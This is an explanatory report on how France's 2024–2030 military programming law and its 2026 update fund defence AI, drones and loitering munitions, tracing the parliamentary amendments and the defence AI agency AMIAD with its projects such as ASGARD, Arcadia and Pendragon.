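# France's 2024–2030 military programming law: funding for defence AI and autonomy

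## What the law funds, and what the 2026 update changed

A military programming law (*loi de programmation militaire*, or LPM) sets France's defence goals and a spending path for several years, which each year's budget must then fund. The law now in force, *LOI no 2023-703 du 1er août 2023* (2023), covers 2024 to 2030. Its articles fix the overall sums. Nearly all of the law's content on artificial intelligence (AI), drones and other autonomous systems is in the annexed report, a long policy document that follows the articles.

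Parliament revised the programme in the summer of 2026. The update, *LOI no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026), adds €36 billion to the defence budget for 2026–2030 and includes an annexed report that supplements the one from 2023. Both reports present AI as a field to develop, but neither gives a budget for it. Drones, by contrast, have a €5 billion budget and numerical targets, several of which the update raised steeply.

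### From programme to budget

A programming law sets out in advance how much the defence ministry should get in payment credits each year, so that the armed forces and their suppliers can plan. It releases no money itself, and the ministry can spend only the credits that Parliament opens each year in the finance law, France's annual budget. The final text, Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à la programmation militaire* (2023), raises the planned credits from €47.2 billion in 2024 to €67.4 billion in 2030, excluding pensions, and Article 4 describes these amounts as a minimum.

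A later budget may still depart from the law. Programming laws do not bind yearly budgets, and few of the older ones kept to their figures, according to *LPM 2024-2030*, an analysis on the French military affairs site Theatrum Belli. The 2019–2025 law did keep to its figures, at least up to 2023.

In its totals, the current law has also held so far. Dominique de Legge's review of the update for the Senate's finance committee, *Avis présenté au nom de la commission des finances* (2026), found that the initial budgets for 2024 and 2025 followed the law's spending path. The 2026 budget anticipated the increase that Parliament had yet to vote, though it fell €200 million short. But the bills that the ministry carries over from one year to the next now exceed €8 billion, and its unpaid commitments reached €117 billion at the end of 2025, more than twice that year's credits. De Legge also estimates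 that between 2023 and 2025, cancelled equipment credits covered about €1.72 billion of running costs elsewhere in the defence budget. Such cuts are probably easy to make in a field without its own budget line, as AI was in 2023.

Funding for the later years is the least certain. The Conseil d'Etat, which advises the government on its bills, observed in its *Avis sur un projet de loi relatif à la programmation militaire* (2023) that the yearly increases were largest in 2028, 2029 and 2030, and that many unknowns affect figures so far ahead. Presidential and parliamentary elections also fall in 2027, in the middle of the programme.

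### Programmed needs and payment credits

The 2023 law sets programmed needs, the planned cost of what the forces are to receive over the seven years, at €413.3 billion and payment credits at €400 billion. Income from outside the budget, such as property sales and rents, is expected to cover €5.9 billion of the gap. De Legge does not accept that the remaining €7.4 billion is income. It consists largely of spending that the ministry expected to put off through deferred bills and ordinary programme delays.

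The report states the envelopes for AI and drones as programmed needs, meaning what the government plans to spend. The €10 billion for innovation and the €5 billion for drones are part of the €413.3 billion total, a little under 2% of which was unfunded from the start. No finance law has to reproduce these amounts line by line.

### The legal force of an annexed report

Article 3 of the 2023 law "approves" the annexed report. In its opinion, the Conseil d'Etat placed the report among the programming provisions, which a bill must keep clearly separate from the "normative" provisions that change the law. It described the report as a summary of the programming exercise, submitted to Parliament for approval. The natural reading is that the report is non-binding, though the Conseil d'Etat did not say so.

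A sentence about research priorities in the 2023 report is unlikely to create a claim to funds, since even an exact sum for a defined group of people did not lead to a payment. The report states, in the present tense, that a group of former auxiliary soldiers receive a single payment of €4,195. The report annexed to the *LOI no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* records that this measure could not take effect and calls for a suitable law or budget text to implement it.

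The law's articles repeat a few of the report's figures: the total credits, the outside income, the provision for military operations and the staff numbers. The funding amounts for innovation and drones and the equipment targets appear only in the report. The update added one relevant rule to the articles. Article 2 now reserves for small and mid-sized firms at least 10% of the credits for upstream studies (*études amont*, the research and technology work that precedes an equipment programme). The 2023 report included only a general wish that such firms should benefit.

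To protect the totals, the update also exempts the defence budget from the precautionary reserve, the share of funds that the government normally holds back at the start of each year. It requires the government to guarantee that the funds will serve only the law's objectives, and to account for this to Parliament before 1 December each year. These clauses make it harder to reduce the funding during the year, but a future Parliament can still vote for a smaller budget.

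### Innovation: €10 billion, and AI somewhere inside it

The 2023 report sets aside €10 billion for innovation, about 2.4% of programmed needs. Much of it goes to upstream studies. The money also pays for the engineering schools and research bodies the ministry supervises, so the €10 billion is not a fund for new weapons, let alone for AI.

The report lists ten priorities for this money:

1. directed-energy weapons
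2. hypervelocity
3. artificial intelligence
4. autonomous systems (robotics, drones, space)
5. the electromagnetic spectrum and electronic warfare
6. communications in all environments
7. sensors that use quantum technologies
8. military versions of new civilian energy technologies
9. stealth
10. quantum computing

AI is third and autonomous systems are fourth in the list of ten themes. French legal texts habitually number their lists, and nothing in the report indicates that the order is a ranking. The list gives no sum for any of the ten, and the report allows it to change as technology does. Of the large demonstrators meant to advance these themes, one is clearly a robot, an ocean-going underwater drone. The others include a spacecraft for action in low orbit and a satellite with a hyperspectral camera.

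The report's stated aim for AI is for the armed forces to process the stream of data from their sensors "autonomously", and so to assess strategic and tactical situations better. "Autonomously" applies to the armed forces, and most likely means that they should be able to do this work for themselves. The stated benefit is a better return on everything the ministry has already spent on sensors. The passage concerns analysis, not choosing or attacking targets, and the report sets no rule on lethal autonomy.

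The text also sets out two cautious steps. The government is to consider creating a dedicated budget line for defence AI software, and to evaluate how AI affects intelligence work and command and control.

The law also funds AI outside the innovation envelope. The report lists €8 billion in planned spending on the ministry's digital support services, twice the figure in the previous law, and includes AI for human resources and management among its examples. The intelligence services have €5.4 billion, part of which is for processing data in bulk, a task likely to involve AI. Total French defence AI spending therefore cannot be calculated from the law, because the innovation envelope includes much that is not AI and some AI funding lies outside it.

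Planned spending on upstream studies rises about 10%, from €6.8 billion in the 2019–2025 law to €7.5 billion in the 2024–2030 law. (Both periods last seven years, and they overlap in 2024 and 2025.) Total equipment spending rises 56%, from €172 billion to €268 billion, and most of the increase goes to buying and maintaining hardware. Major weapons programmes alone go from €59 billion to €100 billion. As a share of equipment spending, upstream studies fall from about 4% to 2.8%.

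### Drones and robots: a separate €5 billion

The €5 billion for "drones and robots" is separate from the €10 billion for innovation, although autonomous systems are among the innovation priorities. According to the Sénat text, the allocations for innovation, space, drones and surface-to-air defence do not overlap, and they exclude pay. Innovation and drones therefore total €15 billion, or 3.6% of programmed needs.

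The €16 billion for munitions cannot be added to these amounts, because that envelope overlaps with the others and may include some of the same items. Loitering munitions, which can wait over an area before they strike, are a likely example. The report mentions them under both drones and munitions, and French texts call them *munitions téléopérées* (remotely operated munitions).

The budget categories reveal little about the subjects they fund, as drone swarms illustrate. The innovation passage lists swarms as an example of a disruptive technology to explore. The drone passage provides for repeated research and trials on swarms to saturate an enemy's defences, "in connection with progress in artificial intelligence", and its item on small frontline drones and loitering munitions sets a goal of swarm flight by 2030. If the two budget envelopes really are separate, the ministry funds swarm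 research from both, and the report doesn't show how that research is divided between them.

The €5 billion covers both a small number of very advanced systems and light, cheap equipment with short development cycles, which the report describes in English as "low cost – low tech". For the cheaper equipment, the plan is to set a target cost, improve the design step by step, and quickly build up a French industry for low-cost loitering munitions. There are also ground robots, which are meant to reduce the forces' exposure by working alongside soldiers and under their control, and underwater drones and robots that can operate down to 6,000 metres.

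For some of this, the equipment table gives the number of systems the forces are to have in service at a given date, whereas the previous programming law gave schedules of orders and deliveries. France had no loitering munitions at the end of 2023 and was to have at least 1,800 by the end of 2030. The army was to go from one tactical drone system with five aircraft to five systems with 28 aircraft, and to arm them. The navy was to go from three ship-based aerial drone systems to ten. The air force had four systems of American Reaper drones. It was to add one system of the Eurodrone, a European project for a large drone that flies at medium altitude for long periods, and to have at least six Eurodrone systems by 2035.

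### The 2026 figures

The original law called for an update before the end of 2027, and the update came more than a year early. Article 1 of the final text that the Sénat adopted approves a new annexed report that "completes" the old one, so the two have to be read together.

| | 2023 law | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Payment credits, 2024–2030 | €400 billion | €436 billion |
| Programmed needs, 2024–2030 | €413.3 billion | no new total |
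| Upstream studies | €7.5 billion | €500 million more over 2026–2030 |
| Loitering munitions | at least 1,800 in service by end of 2030 | deliveries 400% above the original 2026–2030 target |
| Tactical drone systems by 2030 | 5 | at least 40, light systems included |
| Large long-endurance drones by 2030 | 4 Reaper systems, 1 Eurodrone system | Reaper and a first cheaper type |
| AI in the equipment table | no line | a line with goals for 2030 and 2035 |

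The extra credits start at €3.5 billion in 2026 and peak at €9.1 billion in 2028. They raise the defence budget to €63.3 billion in 2027, about double its 2017 level, and to €75.7 billion in 2030.

Some sources give larger totals. De Legge adds the €5.9 billion of outside income to reach €441.6 billion. Großwald's *France's Updated LPM Is Law* gives €449.3 billion, which matches the 2023 programmed needs plus €36 billion. The law does not give that figure and states only that programmed needs stood at €413.3 billion when Parliament fixed them in 2023. Großwald also calls the envelope a ceiling, although an article of the law describes the path as a minimum. Großwald is right that the envelope is not an appropriation and that the 2027 budget is the first real test of the new path.

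By de Legge's count, at least 40% of the new money, over €14 billion, does not buy equipment. It covers a new voluntary national service, operations abroad and at home that earlier budgets had underfunded, staff and running costs, inflation, and the replacement of equipment money already spent on other things. The annexed report lists drones and "operational innovation" among fourteen areas of additional effort but gives no sum for either. It also does not restate the €10 billion and €5 billion envelopes, so readers cannot tell from the law how large they now are.

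Upstream studies are the exception, with €500 million more over 2026–2030. That is 1.4% of the new credits, and would bring the programme's total to about €8 billion. The report lists what the addition is mainly for:

- military uses of quantum technology
- an intermediate tank, to come after the Leclerc
- the roadmap for naval drones
- technology for loitering munitions
- data processing for maritime patrol
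- the strategy for very high altitude, above ordinary air traffic

AI is not among the declared purposes of the only new research funding in the update. It may well receive some of the money through the work on data processing or loitering munitions, and the priorities can change.

The drone targets rose much more. Planned deliveries of loitering munitions increased by 400%, to five times the original number. Applied to the 2023 figure of 1,800, that would give 9,000, but this estimate is uncertain. The 2023 table counted munitions in service at the end of 2030, while the new one compares deliveries between 2026 and 2030, and the government now keeps the quantities secret. The percentage also combines short-, medium- and long-range types. It is still the largest increase for any munition in the table, ahead of guided air-to-ground bombs at 240%. The state will help pay for priority production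 capacity for loitering munitions and for interceptor drones, which the report now treats as a separate category.

The target for tactical drone systems rises from five to at least 40, partly because it now includes a light type that the 2023 target did not, which the navy and air force will also use. At least 80 systems are due by 2035. Every combat group or vehicle is to have at least one drone system for ordinary soldiers by 2030; the forces had about 2,000 of these drones at the end of 2024. The air force is to begin trials around 2028 of drones that fly alongside its Rafale fighter, and a demonstrator of a stealthy combat drone is due by about 2035.

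The update removes the Eurodrone from the plan, both the single system due by 2030 and the six due by 2035. The stated reasons are that it now looks less suited to high-intensity war and that French manufacturers have begun to offer cheaper drones for the same role. The first of these cheaper drones are due to join the Reapers by 2030. The report doesn't specify how many, so a larger fleet, the main argument for buying cheaper aircraft, is still only an expectation.

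The 2026 update also added AI content to both the text and the equipment table. The new report calls for AI throughout the forces, from data collection to decision support, with research based on French and European technology. This is broader than the sensor analysis of 2023. AI and digital tools are also meant to free staff for new capabilities, because the ministry's workforce target stays at 275,000 full-time posts.

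The new line in the equipment table starts from basic software components and limited computing power at the end of 2024. By 2030 the forces are to use AI on all their networks, and by 2035 they are to have a renewed supercomputer and organise their work around data. The line lists the data-processing system ARTEMIS.IA, the supercomputer ASGARD and the combat robot project Pendragon. Most other lines count aircraft, ships or vehicles, which a member of Parliament can check against deliveries. The 2030 target of "use of AI on all networks" has no quantity, performance measure or cost, so the ministry could meet it with very different amounts of AI.

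## How Parliament changed the provisions on AI and drones

Parliament kept the €10 billion for innovation and the €5 billion for drones but rewrote much of the surrounding text. When the 2023 bill reached the floor of the National Assembly, the lower house, its annexed report did not list AI as a research priority and made no commitment on AI software. The Assembly added AI as a research priority in early June, and three weeks later the Senate, the upper house, added the commitment on AI software and most of the detail on drones. The chambers also disagreed over how fast total defence spending should rise, and the Senate got part of what it wanted.

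### The passage of the 2023 law

The government chose the accelerated procedure, under which each chamber reads a bill once before a joint committee of deputies and senators seeks a compromise. The Assembly's defence committee went first and adopted 229 of the 721 amendments it discussed, according to Jean-Michel Jacques, one of the bill's rapporteurs, in Theatrum Belli's *Audition du ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants* (2024).

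The floor debate opened on 22 May, and the annexed report took up much of the first week. Deputies were still amending it on 26 May, according to the sitting papers in the Assemblée nationale's *Programmation militaire 2024-2030* (2023). The Assembly adopted the bill on 7 June and the Senate adopted its own version on 29 June. Jacques, Thillaye and Cambon reported on the joint committee's work on 10 July in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire* (2023). The Assembly gave its final approval on 12 July and the Senate on 13 July.

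Once a joint committee has agreed on a text, members can amend it only with the government's consent. The Assembly therefore never held an ordinary floor debate on the Senate's AI provisions, and voted on them as part of the whole bill.

The table compares the defence committee's text of 12 May with the first-reading versions of the Assemblée nationale (2023) and the Sénat.

| | Assembly committee, 12 May | Assembly, 7 June | Senate, 29 June |
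|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation and drone envelopes | €10 billion and €5 billion | same | same |
| Intelligence envelope | €5 billion | €5 billion | €5.4 billion |
| AI as a research priority | no list of priorities | third of nine | third of ten |
| Stated aim for military AI | none | none | analysis of sensor data |
| Budget line for AI software | no | no | "will be considered" |
| Study of AI's effects on intelligence and command | no | no | yes, no date |
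| "Trusted drones" label | no | no | by the end of 2024 |
| French loitering-munition industry | yes | yes | yes, "quickly" and at low cost |
| Drone swarms | flight by 2030 | also an example of innovation | also research linked to AI |

### Artificial intelligence

In the committee's text, AI appeared in two places. The introduction listed it with space, cybersecurity, drones and quantum computing as a technology the forces had to anticipate. A table on support services mentioned it as a way to improve human resources and management. The single paragraph on innovation covered demonstrators, faster deployment and small firms, and did not mention AI.

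The Assembly replaced that paragraph with a longer passage and the numbered list of priorities. Amendment 296 is the only amendment cited in the margin beside the list, so the list probably came from it. The Assembly's version included AI among the priorities but did not state its purpose.

The Senate wrote the passage on sensor data and added the promises of a budget line for AI software and a study of AI's effects. The final law kept all of these. It also kept a tenth priority, laser communications through the atmosphere, but broadened it to communications in all environments.

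A separate budget line would have let Parliament see each year how much the ministry planned to spend on AI software. But the Senate used the verb *envisager* (to consider), so the government could still decide against one. Neither AI promise has a deadline or requires a report to Parliament, although legislators set such conditions for other technologies in the same bill. The Assembly's June version called for a government report on military uses of quantum technology within two years, and for another on the cyber threat. The Senate gave the government until the end of 2024 to create the drone label.

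### Drones and loitering munitions

The committee's text already included the aim of a French loitering-munition industry, so that aim came from either the government or the committee. The Assembly left the sentence unchanged. The Senate inserted "quickly" and "at low cost", and added the plan for step-by-step development to a target cost. It also wanted to extend a state support scheme for strategically vital firms to the drone sector, with the stated purpose of helping manufacturers whose production did not depend on foreign supplies.

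Parliament added the target of at least 1,800 loitering munitions by the end of 2030 to the report late, most likely on the Senate floor or in the joint committee. The target is not in the Assembly's equipment table of 7 June, or in the land-forces lines of the table that the Senate committee approved on 14 June, where the army's other drones appear. Until then, the bill included a plan to build an industry for these weapons but set no minimum quantity for the forces to own.

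The Senate proposed the "trusted drones" label, which the government was to set up with ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. ANSSI's role suggests that the label mainly concerned the security of the drones' software and data. Just before the label, the Senate's version proposes multi-year contracts that pool the needs of several state services, to make buying small reconnaissance drones simpler. Together, the two measures would help the state buy commercial drones in larger numbers without vetting each model from scratch.

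The provisions on swarms came in three stages. The committee's text included the goal of swarm flight by 2030, under drones. The Assembly then named swarms as an example of a disruptive technology, under innovation. The Senate later added the research and trials linked to AI, again under drones. This probably explains why swarms appear under two budget envelopes.

Each chamber also added individual projects. In a note to the equipment table, the Assembly provided for a drone to accompany the Rafale fighter, based on work on the earlier Neuron demonstrator. The Senate set a 2027 deadline for arming the Patroller, the army's tactical drone, and asked for better data links between drones and two types of helicopter. The Assembly also inserted a sentence on human control of drones, but it does not appear in the Senate's version of the passage.

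### Sovereignty

Both chambers pushed for French equipment, and the Senate went further, most clearly in the passage on munitions. The committee's text provided for acquiring "new capabilities", including loitering munitions. The Assembly added that these should be "sovereign if possible", and the Senate deleted "if possible".

The Assembly had taken a firmer line on naval equipment. Its version called for underwater drones and robots to be developed in France with the national defence industry, and favoured a sovereign solution for the navy's ship-based aerial drone. But for mine warfare, it wanted France to move closer to Belgium and the Netherlands in choosing a ship. Both chambers kept the American Reaper and the European Eurodrone in the equipment table, so neither asked for an all-French drone fleet.

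### The pace of spending

The Senate wanted defence spending to reach 2% of gross domestic product (GDP) from 2025. The final law kept the Assembly's wording, which set the target for between 2025 and 2027. The Assembly had also specified that military pensions count towards the 2%. The credits planned in the law exclude pensions, so the target can be met even if those credits stay below 2% of GDP.

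The Senate had more success with the yearly figures. Theatrum Belli reports that pressure from the Senate brought €2.3 billion forward to 2024–2027. Readers can check this by comparing the yearly spending in the bill sent to the Senate on 7 June with that in the final law.

| € billion | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly, June 2023 | 47.04 | 50.04 | 53.04 | 56.04 | 60.32 | 64.61 | 68.91 |
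| Final law | 47.2 | 50.5 | 53.7 | 56.9 | 60.4 | 63.9 | 67.4 |

The final figures up to 2029 are also in the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi actualisant la programmation militaire*, a committee document from 2026. (It gives €67.7 billion for 2030, which would take the total above €400 billion and is probably a misprint.)

For 2024–2027, the Assembly's path totals €206.16 billion and the final one €208.3 billion, a difference of about €2.1 billion. If the Assembly's figures are rounded to one decimal place, as the law's are, the difference is exactly €2.3 billion, so the report is correct, allowing for rounding.

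The money came from 2029 and 2030, and the seven-year total stayed at €400 billion. Under the Assembly's path, the budget would have grown by €3 billion a year until 2027 and by €4.3 billion a year after that. In the final law, every yearly increase from 2025 is between €3.2 billion and €3.5 billion. This partly addresses the Conseil d'État's concern about large increases in the last three years, because less of the growth now depends on the government that takes office after the 2027 elections.

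AI research probably gained little from the change. According to Theatrum Belli, the ministry could use the earlier money only for needs it could meet quickly, such as training, munitions and maintenance. Loitering munitions might have qualified if manufacturers could deliver them in time.

### The 2026 update

The update also went through the accelerated procedure. The Assembly adopted its version of the *Projet de loi actualisant la programmation militaire* (2026) on 19 May, and the Sénat amended it on 9 June. The joint committee issued its report, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire* (Chenevard, Thiériot and Perrin, 2026), on 23 June, and the final votes were on 30 June and 1 July.

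Spending again moved to earlier years during the bill's passage. The table before the Assembly's defence committee showed extra credits of €8 billion in 2028 and a peak of €9 billion in both 2029 and 2030. In the law, the peak comes in 2028 and the planned budget for 2030 is €0.6 billion lower. The committee's version kept the 2% window and added a target of 2.5% of GDP in 2030.

The new annexed report calls for AI throughout the forces in wording that resembles Assembly amendment 450, so the sentence may have come from that amendment. The report also requires AI research to draw on French and European technology. The Senate had set a stricter condition for drone makers in 2023, when it asked for production free of foreign supplies.

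Some deputies wanted a stronger commitment on drones. In *Amendement N°DN104* (2026), Bloch, Chaix and Valentin, of the right-wing Union des droites pour la République group, proposed making a sovereign drone industry a priority of the update, covering the whole supply chain from propulsion to onboard software. A related amendment from the same group, published by the Assemblée nationale, focused on short- and medium-range drones, including loitering munitions. The group argued that the war in Ukraine had shown how central drones now are. But it accepted that sovereignty had to be balanced against technical performance and production costs, and it gave "absolute priority" to the forces' operational needs. In the longer term, it wanted to rely less on suppliers outside Europe for critical components.

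Under Article 7 of the bill, a firm would owe the state a royalty if it sold a product that the state had helped to pay for under a defence contract to another customer, or licensed the product's software separately. The royalty would be capped at the value of the public investment, adjusted for inflation. The Assembly's defence committee made only small changes to the article's wording. This rule could matter more than anything in the annexed report to companies that develop military AI with public money and hope to export it.

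A group of senators still found the effort on drones too small. According to Theatrum Belli's *Guerre des drones*, they calculated that drones receive 1.25% of the programme's funding under the 2023 law and 1.92% after the update. The first figure corresponds to €5 billion out of €400 billion. If the senators calculated the second in the same way, the update raises planned spending on drones to about €8.4 billion, a total not stated in the law.

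## The defence AI agency, AMIAD, and its programmes

The government created the defence ministry's AI agency, AMIAD (*Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense*), by decree in April 2024, almost nine months after the programming law. The law did not call for such an agency, and AMIAD appears in neither annexed report, but money from the programme now helps to pay for it. The ministry has spoken of about €2 billion for AI by 2030. The DGA (*Direction générale de l'armement*), the state's arms procurement agency, is still responsible for many of the projects behind that figure.

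### How the agency came about

Armed forces minister Sébastien Lecornu announced AMIAD on 8 March 2024 at the École polytechnique, an engineering school that his ministry supervises. In *Ordre du jour de Monsieur Sébastien Lecornu, ministre des Armées*, Lecornu (2024) compared the agency to the atomic energy commission that Charles de Gaulle set up in 1945 to start France's nuclear deterrent. AMIAD was meant to give France command of AI without depending on other powers. Lecornu promised 300 engineers and doctoral researchers, and a classified AI supercomputer in 2025 that would be the most powerful in Europe. The speech's only reference to the programming law concerns €1 billion for the school itself.

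Decree no. 2024-376 of 23 April 2024 founded AMIAD and took effect on 1 May. The Ministère des Armées' *Instruction relative à l’organisation et au fonctionnement de l’agence ministérielle* (2024) gives the details and cites an earlier instruction of 18 January on the ministry's AI strategy. The director, Bertrand Rondepierre, started work on 1 February, five weeks before the public announcement. He gave that date to the Assembly's defence committee on 29 January 2025, in a hearing transcribed in Theatrum Belli's *Audition du directeur de l’agence ministérielle pour l’intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD)* (2025).

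Anne Le Hénanff, a deputy who reviewed part of the 2025 defence budget for the Assemblée nationale, attributed AMIAD's creation to the shock caused by ChatGPT. The ministry had published an AI roadmap in 2018, and a small cell in the defence innovation agency (AID) had coordinated the ministry's AI work since then. AMIAD took over that role, and about fifty specialists from existing ministry teams joined it from September 2024.

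Le Hénanff wrote that the 2023 annexed report mentioned AI only in passing. That slightly understates AI's place among the ten research priorities. She explained that AI became a spending priority later, when the ministry made its annual adjustment to the programme. Rondepierre called the result an "AI patch" within the programming law. The law's yearly totals did not change until 2026, so the money presumably came from other items in the programme. The Ministère des Armées now counts AMIAD's creation among the results of the law's first year.

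The government does not appear to have created the separate budget line for AI software that the Senate had asked it to consider. In October 2024, Le Hénanff found that research money for AI still fell under several budget objectives, which made the total hard to judge, and she asked for a clearer presentation. An amendment to the 2026 budget, published by the Assemblée nationale, shows four broad defence programmes, none of them for AI. AMIAD has its own spending unit, which its director manages, but this is an administrative subdivision of the budget that Parliament does not vote on.

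### Status, sites and staff

AMIAD is a *service à compétence nationale*, a ministry department with a nationwide remit. Its director reports to the minister, can sign defence contracts and acts as the ministry's technical authority on AI. The minister chairs the executive committee on AI strategy, whose permanent members include the chief of the defence staff and the head of the DGA.

AMIAD's main site is at Bruz, near Rennes, on the grounds of the DGA's centre for information technology and electronic warfare. It also has a research centre on the École polytechnique campus at Palaiseau and a small office at the ministry's headquarters in Paris. *Intelligence artificielle*, an article on the website of the French intelligence veterans' association AASSDN, reports that Bruz has since gained a new building and that the ministry has designated defence AI an essential security interest of the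 nation.

AMIAD grew quickly at first. In late October 2024 the Ministère des Armées (2024) announced that the agency's 100th engineer was about to join, ahead of schedule. On 1 January 2025 the agency had 105 people, and Rondepierre expected 115 within months. The plan was for 200 posts in 2025 and 300 from 2026, so the agency had to nearly triple in two years. Of the 300 posts, 250 are to be at the technical centre and 50 in research, according to the ministry's early 2025 press kit, *L’IA enjeux de défense*.

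Deputies asked whether civil service pay would put off the best candidates. Rondepierre replied that a newer pay scale for digital jobs had removed this obstacle, although the state still could not match private salaries. He expected many recruits to leave later for large companies, and thought this would benefit the French and European AI sector. About thirty posts are for soldiers on tours of two to three years, who are meant to take what they learn back to the forces.

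### What the agency does

The agency's remit covers three kinds of AI. The first helps run the ministry, in fields such as human resources and finance. The second supports operations, for example by analysing satellite images. The third is built into weapons and vehicles, where it has to work in real time.

AMIAD builds some tools itself, commissions others, and develops some jointly with companies. Rondepierre presented the in-house work as a change of direction, because the ministry had spent decades moving technical work to contractors. The ministry needs its own experts partly because much of its data is secret and cannot leave, and partly because it wants full control of any AI connected with nuclear deterrence.

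AMIAD's first products were modest in scale. It delivered a chatbot for ministry staff in 2024. With the army, it has worked on PROTEUS, a 20 mm anti-aircraft gun fitted with a camera and a computer. The software predicts where a small drone will be and shows the gunner where to aim. DEMAIA detects enemy vehicles in video from an armoured vehicle's sights and alerts the crew. OASIS, a demonstrator that AMIAD designed with the DGA, identifies drones by their radio signals and jams them selectively. The ministry counted more than 400 uses of AI in early 2025, including ideas as well as tools in service.

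AMIAD depends heavily on the DGA, which hosts its main site and handles part of its recruitment and purchasing. The DGA also keeps control of most large equipment programmes, even when they contain AI. The division of work between AMIAD and the innovation agency (AID) is less clear. AMIAD supplies technical expertise on AI, while the AID still leads on innovation that uses it. The armed forces have their own data and AI centres, 15 across the ministry, and AMIAD is supposed to coordinate their work without taking it over.

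Le Hénanff thought this arrangement too vague. She had found services working on similar projects and companies worried about whom to deal with. At least six bodies in the ministry have a role in AI or digital technology, and she wanted AMIAD to have strong powers over them so that it did not become one more office to consult. Rondepierre defended the looser approach. He told deputies that the agency had deliberately avoided taking over other services' work and that the "balancing act" was working well for the moment. But he acknowledged that he did not run all the programmes concerned and sometimes met with reluctance.

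### The €2 billion for AI

The total itself varies. Jean-Michel Jacques, who chaired the January 2025 hearing, spoke of more than €2 billion by 2030, and Rondepierre used a figure of €1.8 billion that the minister had announced. Le Hénanff gave "nearly" €2 billion for 2024–2030 and is the only one of the three to explain what it covers:

- the creation of AMIAD
- buildings at Bruz and for the supercomputer at Suresnes, outside Paris
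- computing capacity, including graphics processors
- AI tools and the doctrine for using them
- data, including a move to cloud computing

The figure therefore includes construction and ordinary digital modernisation. Spread evenly, €2 billion would be about €285 million a year, or roughly 0.5% of the programmed needs set in 2023.

Only part of the €2 billion probably falls within the €10 billion for innovation, so adding the two would count some money twice. AI research belongs in the innovation envelope because upstream studies do. But the budget programme for preparing and using the forces funds the supercomputer, while a separate programme funds upstream studies. The cloud work looks more like the digital support services that the 2023 report budgets separately.

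No yearly breakdown appears to be public for any budget from 2024 to the 2027 bill. The public amounts are small and concern AMIAD. Its running budget for 2025 was about €2 million, or €10,000 for each of the 200 planned posts, so salaries and large projects must be funded from elsewhere. Lecornu announced €15 million of investment when he opened the research centre in March 2025, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (2025). During the debate on the 2026 budget, a group of deputies that included Thierry Tesson of the right-wing Rassemblement national proposed moving a further €10 million to the agency from the programme that funds defence research and intelligence, according to the text published by the Assemblée nationale.

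The rest is hard to trace. At the hearing, the deputy Frank Giletti noted that the 2025 budget authorised €700 million of commitments for a combat drone, and asked how much of this was for AI. Rondepierre gave no figure and replied that the DGA ran that programme.

### ASGARD, the supercomputer

ASGARD is a classified supercomputer for training and running AI models, housed in the Mont-Valérien fort at Suresnes. It is meant to handle data up to the level "Secret Spécial France", which is reserved for French nationals. Le Hénanff listed several reasons for building it. The ministry wants models without the restrictions of commercial products and does not want to rely on foreign models that might stop being open. Training its own models also lowers the risk of tampering or hidden back doors. And some of the most useful data, such as radar images and sonar tracks, is secret or in unusual formats.

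The ministry expected to award the contract by the end of 2024 and take delivery by the end of 2025. As of October 2024, it had not disclosed the cost because the tender was still open. Emmanuelle Hoffman, another deputy at the hearing, named the suppliers as Orange and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American company. The project, which is intended to make France independent in AI, therefore relies on a foreign company for its equipment.

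Rondepierre said that retraining one large language model for defence would have tied up the ministry's entire existing computer. Such machines also become obsolete within a few years. This probably explains why the 2026 equipment table already includes a renewed supercomputer by 2035.

### ARTEMIS.IA and Arcadia

ARTEMIS.IA is the ministry's system for processing large amounts of data. In 2024, the Ministère des Armées described it as a secure base for deploying AI services and listed it among the investments behind a new generative AI platform for its staff. Le Hénanff gave it as an example of duplication because some services had begun AI projects that could overlap with it. The 2026 equipment table has no separate target for ARTEMIS.IA, only the general one for AI on all networks.

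Arcadia, a newer project for an AI-assisted command system, is now the clearest example of the wish to avoid foreign data-processing software. In October 2026 the chief of the defence staff argued that France could rely on neither China nor the United States to master its data (Boursorama, *IA de défense*, 2026). *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »* (Lausson, 2026) presents Arcadia as the French answer to Maven, a system from the American company Palantir. Arcadia was shown to the press on 29 September and will not enter service before the end of 2027.

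Arcadia could cost billions of euros, according to La Lettre's *Thales* (2026), which names Thales, Systematic and ChapsVision as competitors for the contracts. Even the low end of that range would equal or exceed the €2 billion the ministry had announced for all AI and data work up to 2030. Either much of Arcadia's money will come later or from other parts of the budget, or the €2 billion figure is out of date. France also sought European funding for the project and failed to get it. According to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026), the project looked too French beside shortlisted bids with about ten manufacturers from several countries.

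### Agreements with companies and allies

AMIAD's best-known partner is Mistral AI, the French developer of language models. The two were to sign a memorandum of understanding on 4 March 2025, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration du pôle recherche de l'AMIAD par Sébastien Lecornu, ministre des Armées* (2025). Rondepierre thought the partnership would give the ministry Mistral's skills and give Mistral experience with unusual data such as hyperspectral images. But he did not want to turn Mistral into a defence company, which would distract it from its main business. By October 2026 the partnership's uses included drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and controlling the Pendragon robots, according to Thierry's *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (2026), which draws on an interview with AMIAD's deputy director for technology.

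The agency has also signed an agreement on future air combat with the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation, according to Theatrum Belli's *Collaboration entre Dassault Aviation et l’Agence ministérielle pour l’IA de défense*. Rondepierre had told deputies that air combat algorithms would first learn to fly and fight in the air force's simulators. AMIAD would look at how to put them in a real aircraft only after that, and he gave no date.

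AMIAD and the engineering school ENSTA agreed on 18 February 2026 to create a joint laboratory for robots and drones, according to Theatrum Belli's *Ministère des Armées* (2026). Several allied countries are due to work together at a centre in Rennes from summer 2027 to develop and evaluate military AI and make their systems compatible. Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l’IA de défense* (2026) calls the centre the International Center for Artificial Intelligence in Defence.

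### Pendragon, the robotic combat unit

Pendragon is a plan for a combat unit of drones and ground robots that coordinate to reach a military objective. It grew out of Vulcain, a programme begun in 2021 to bring AI-equipped robots onto the battlefield by 2040. The war in Ukraine convinced the army that this timetable was too slow, according to Revue Conflits' *« What was expected for 2030 or 2035 will arrive much sooner »*. AMIAD now runs the project with the army's Future Combat Command.

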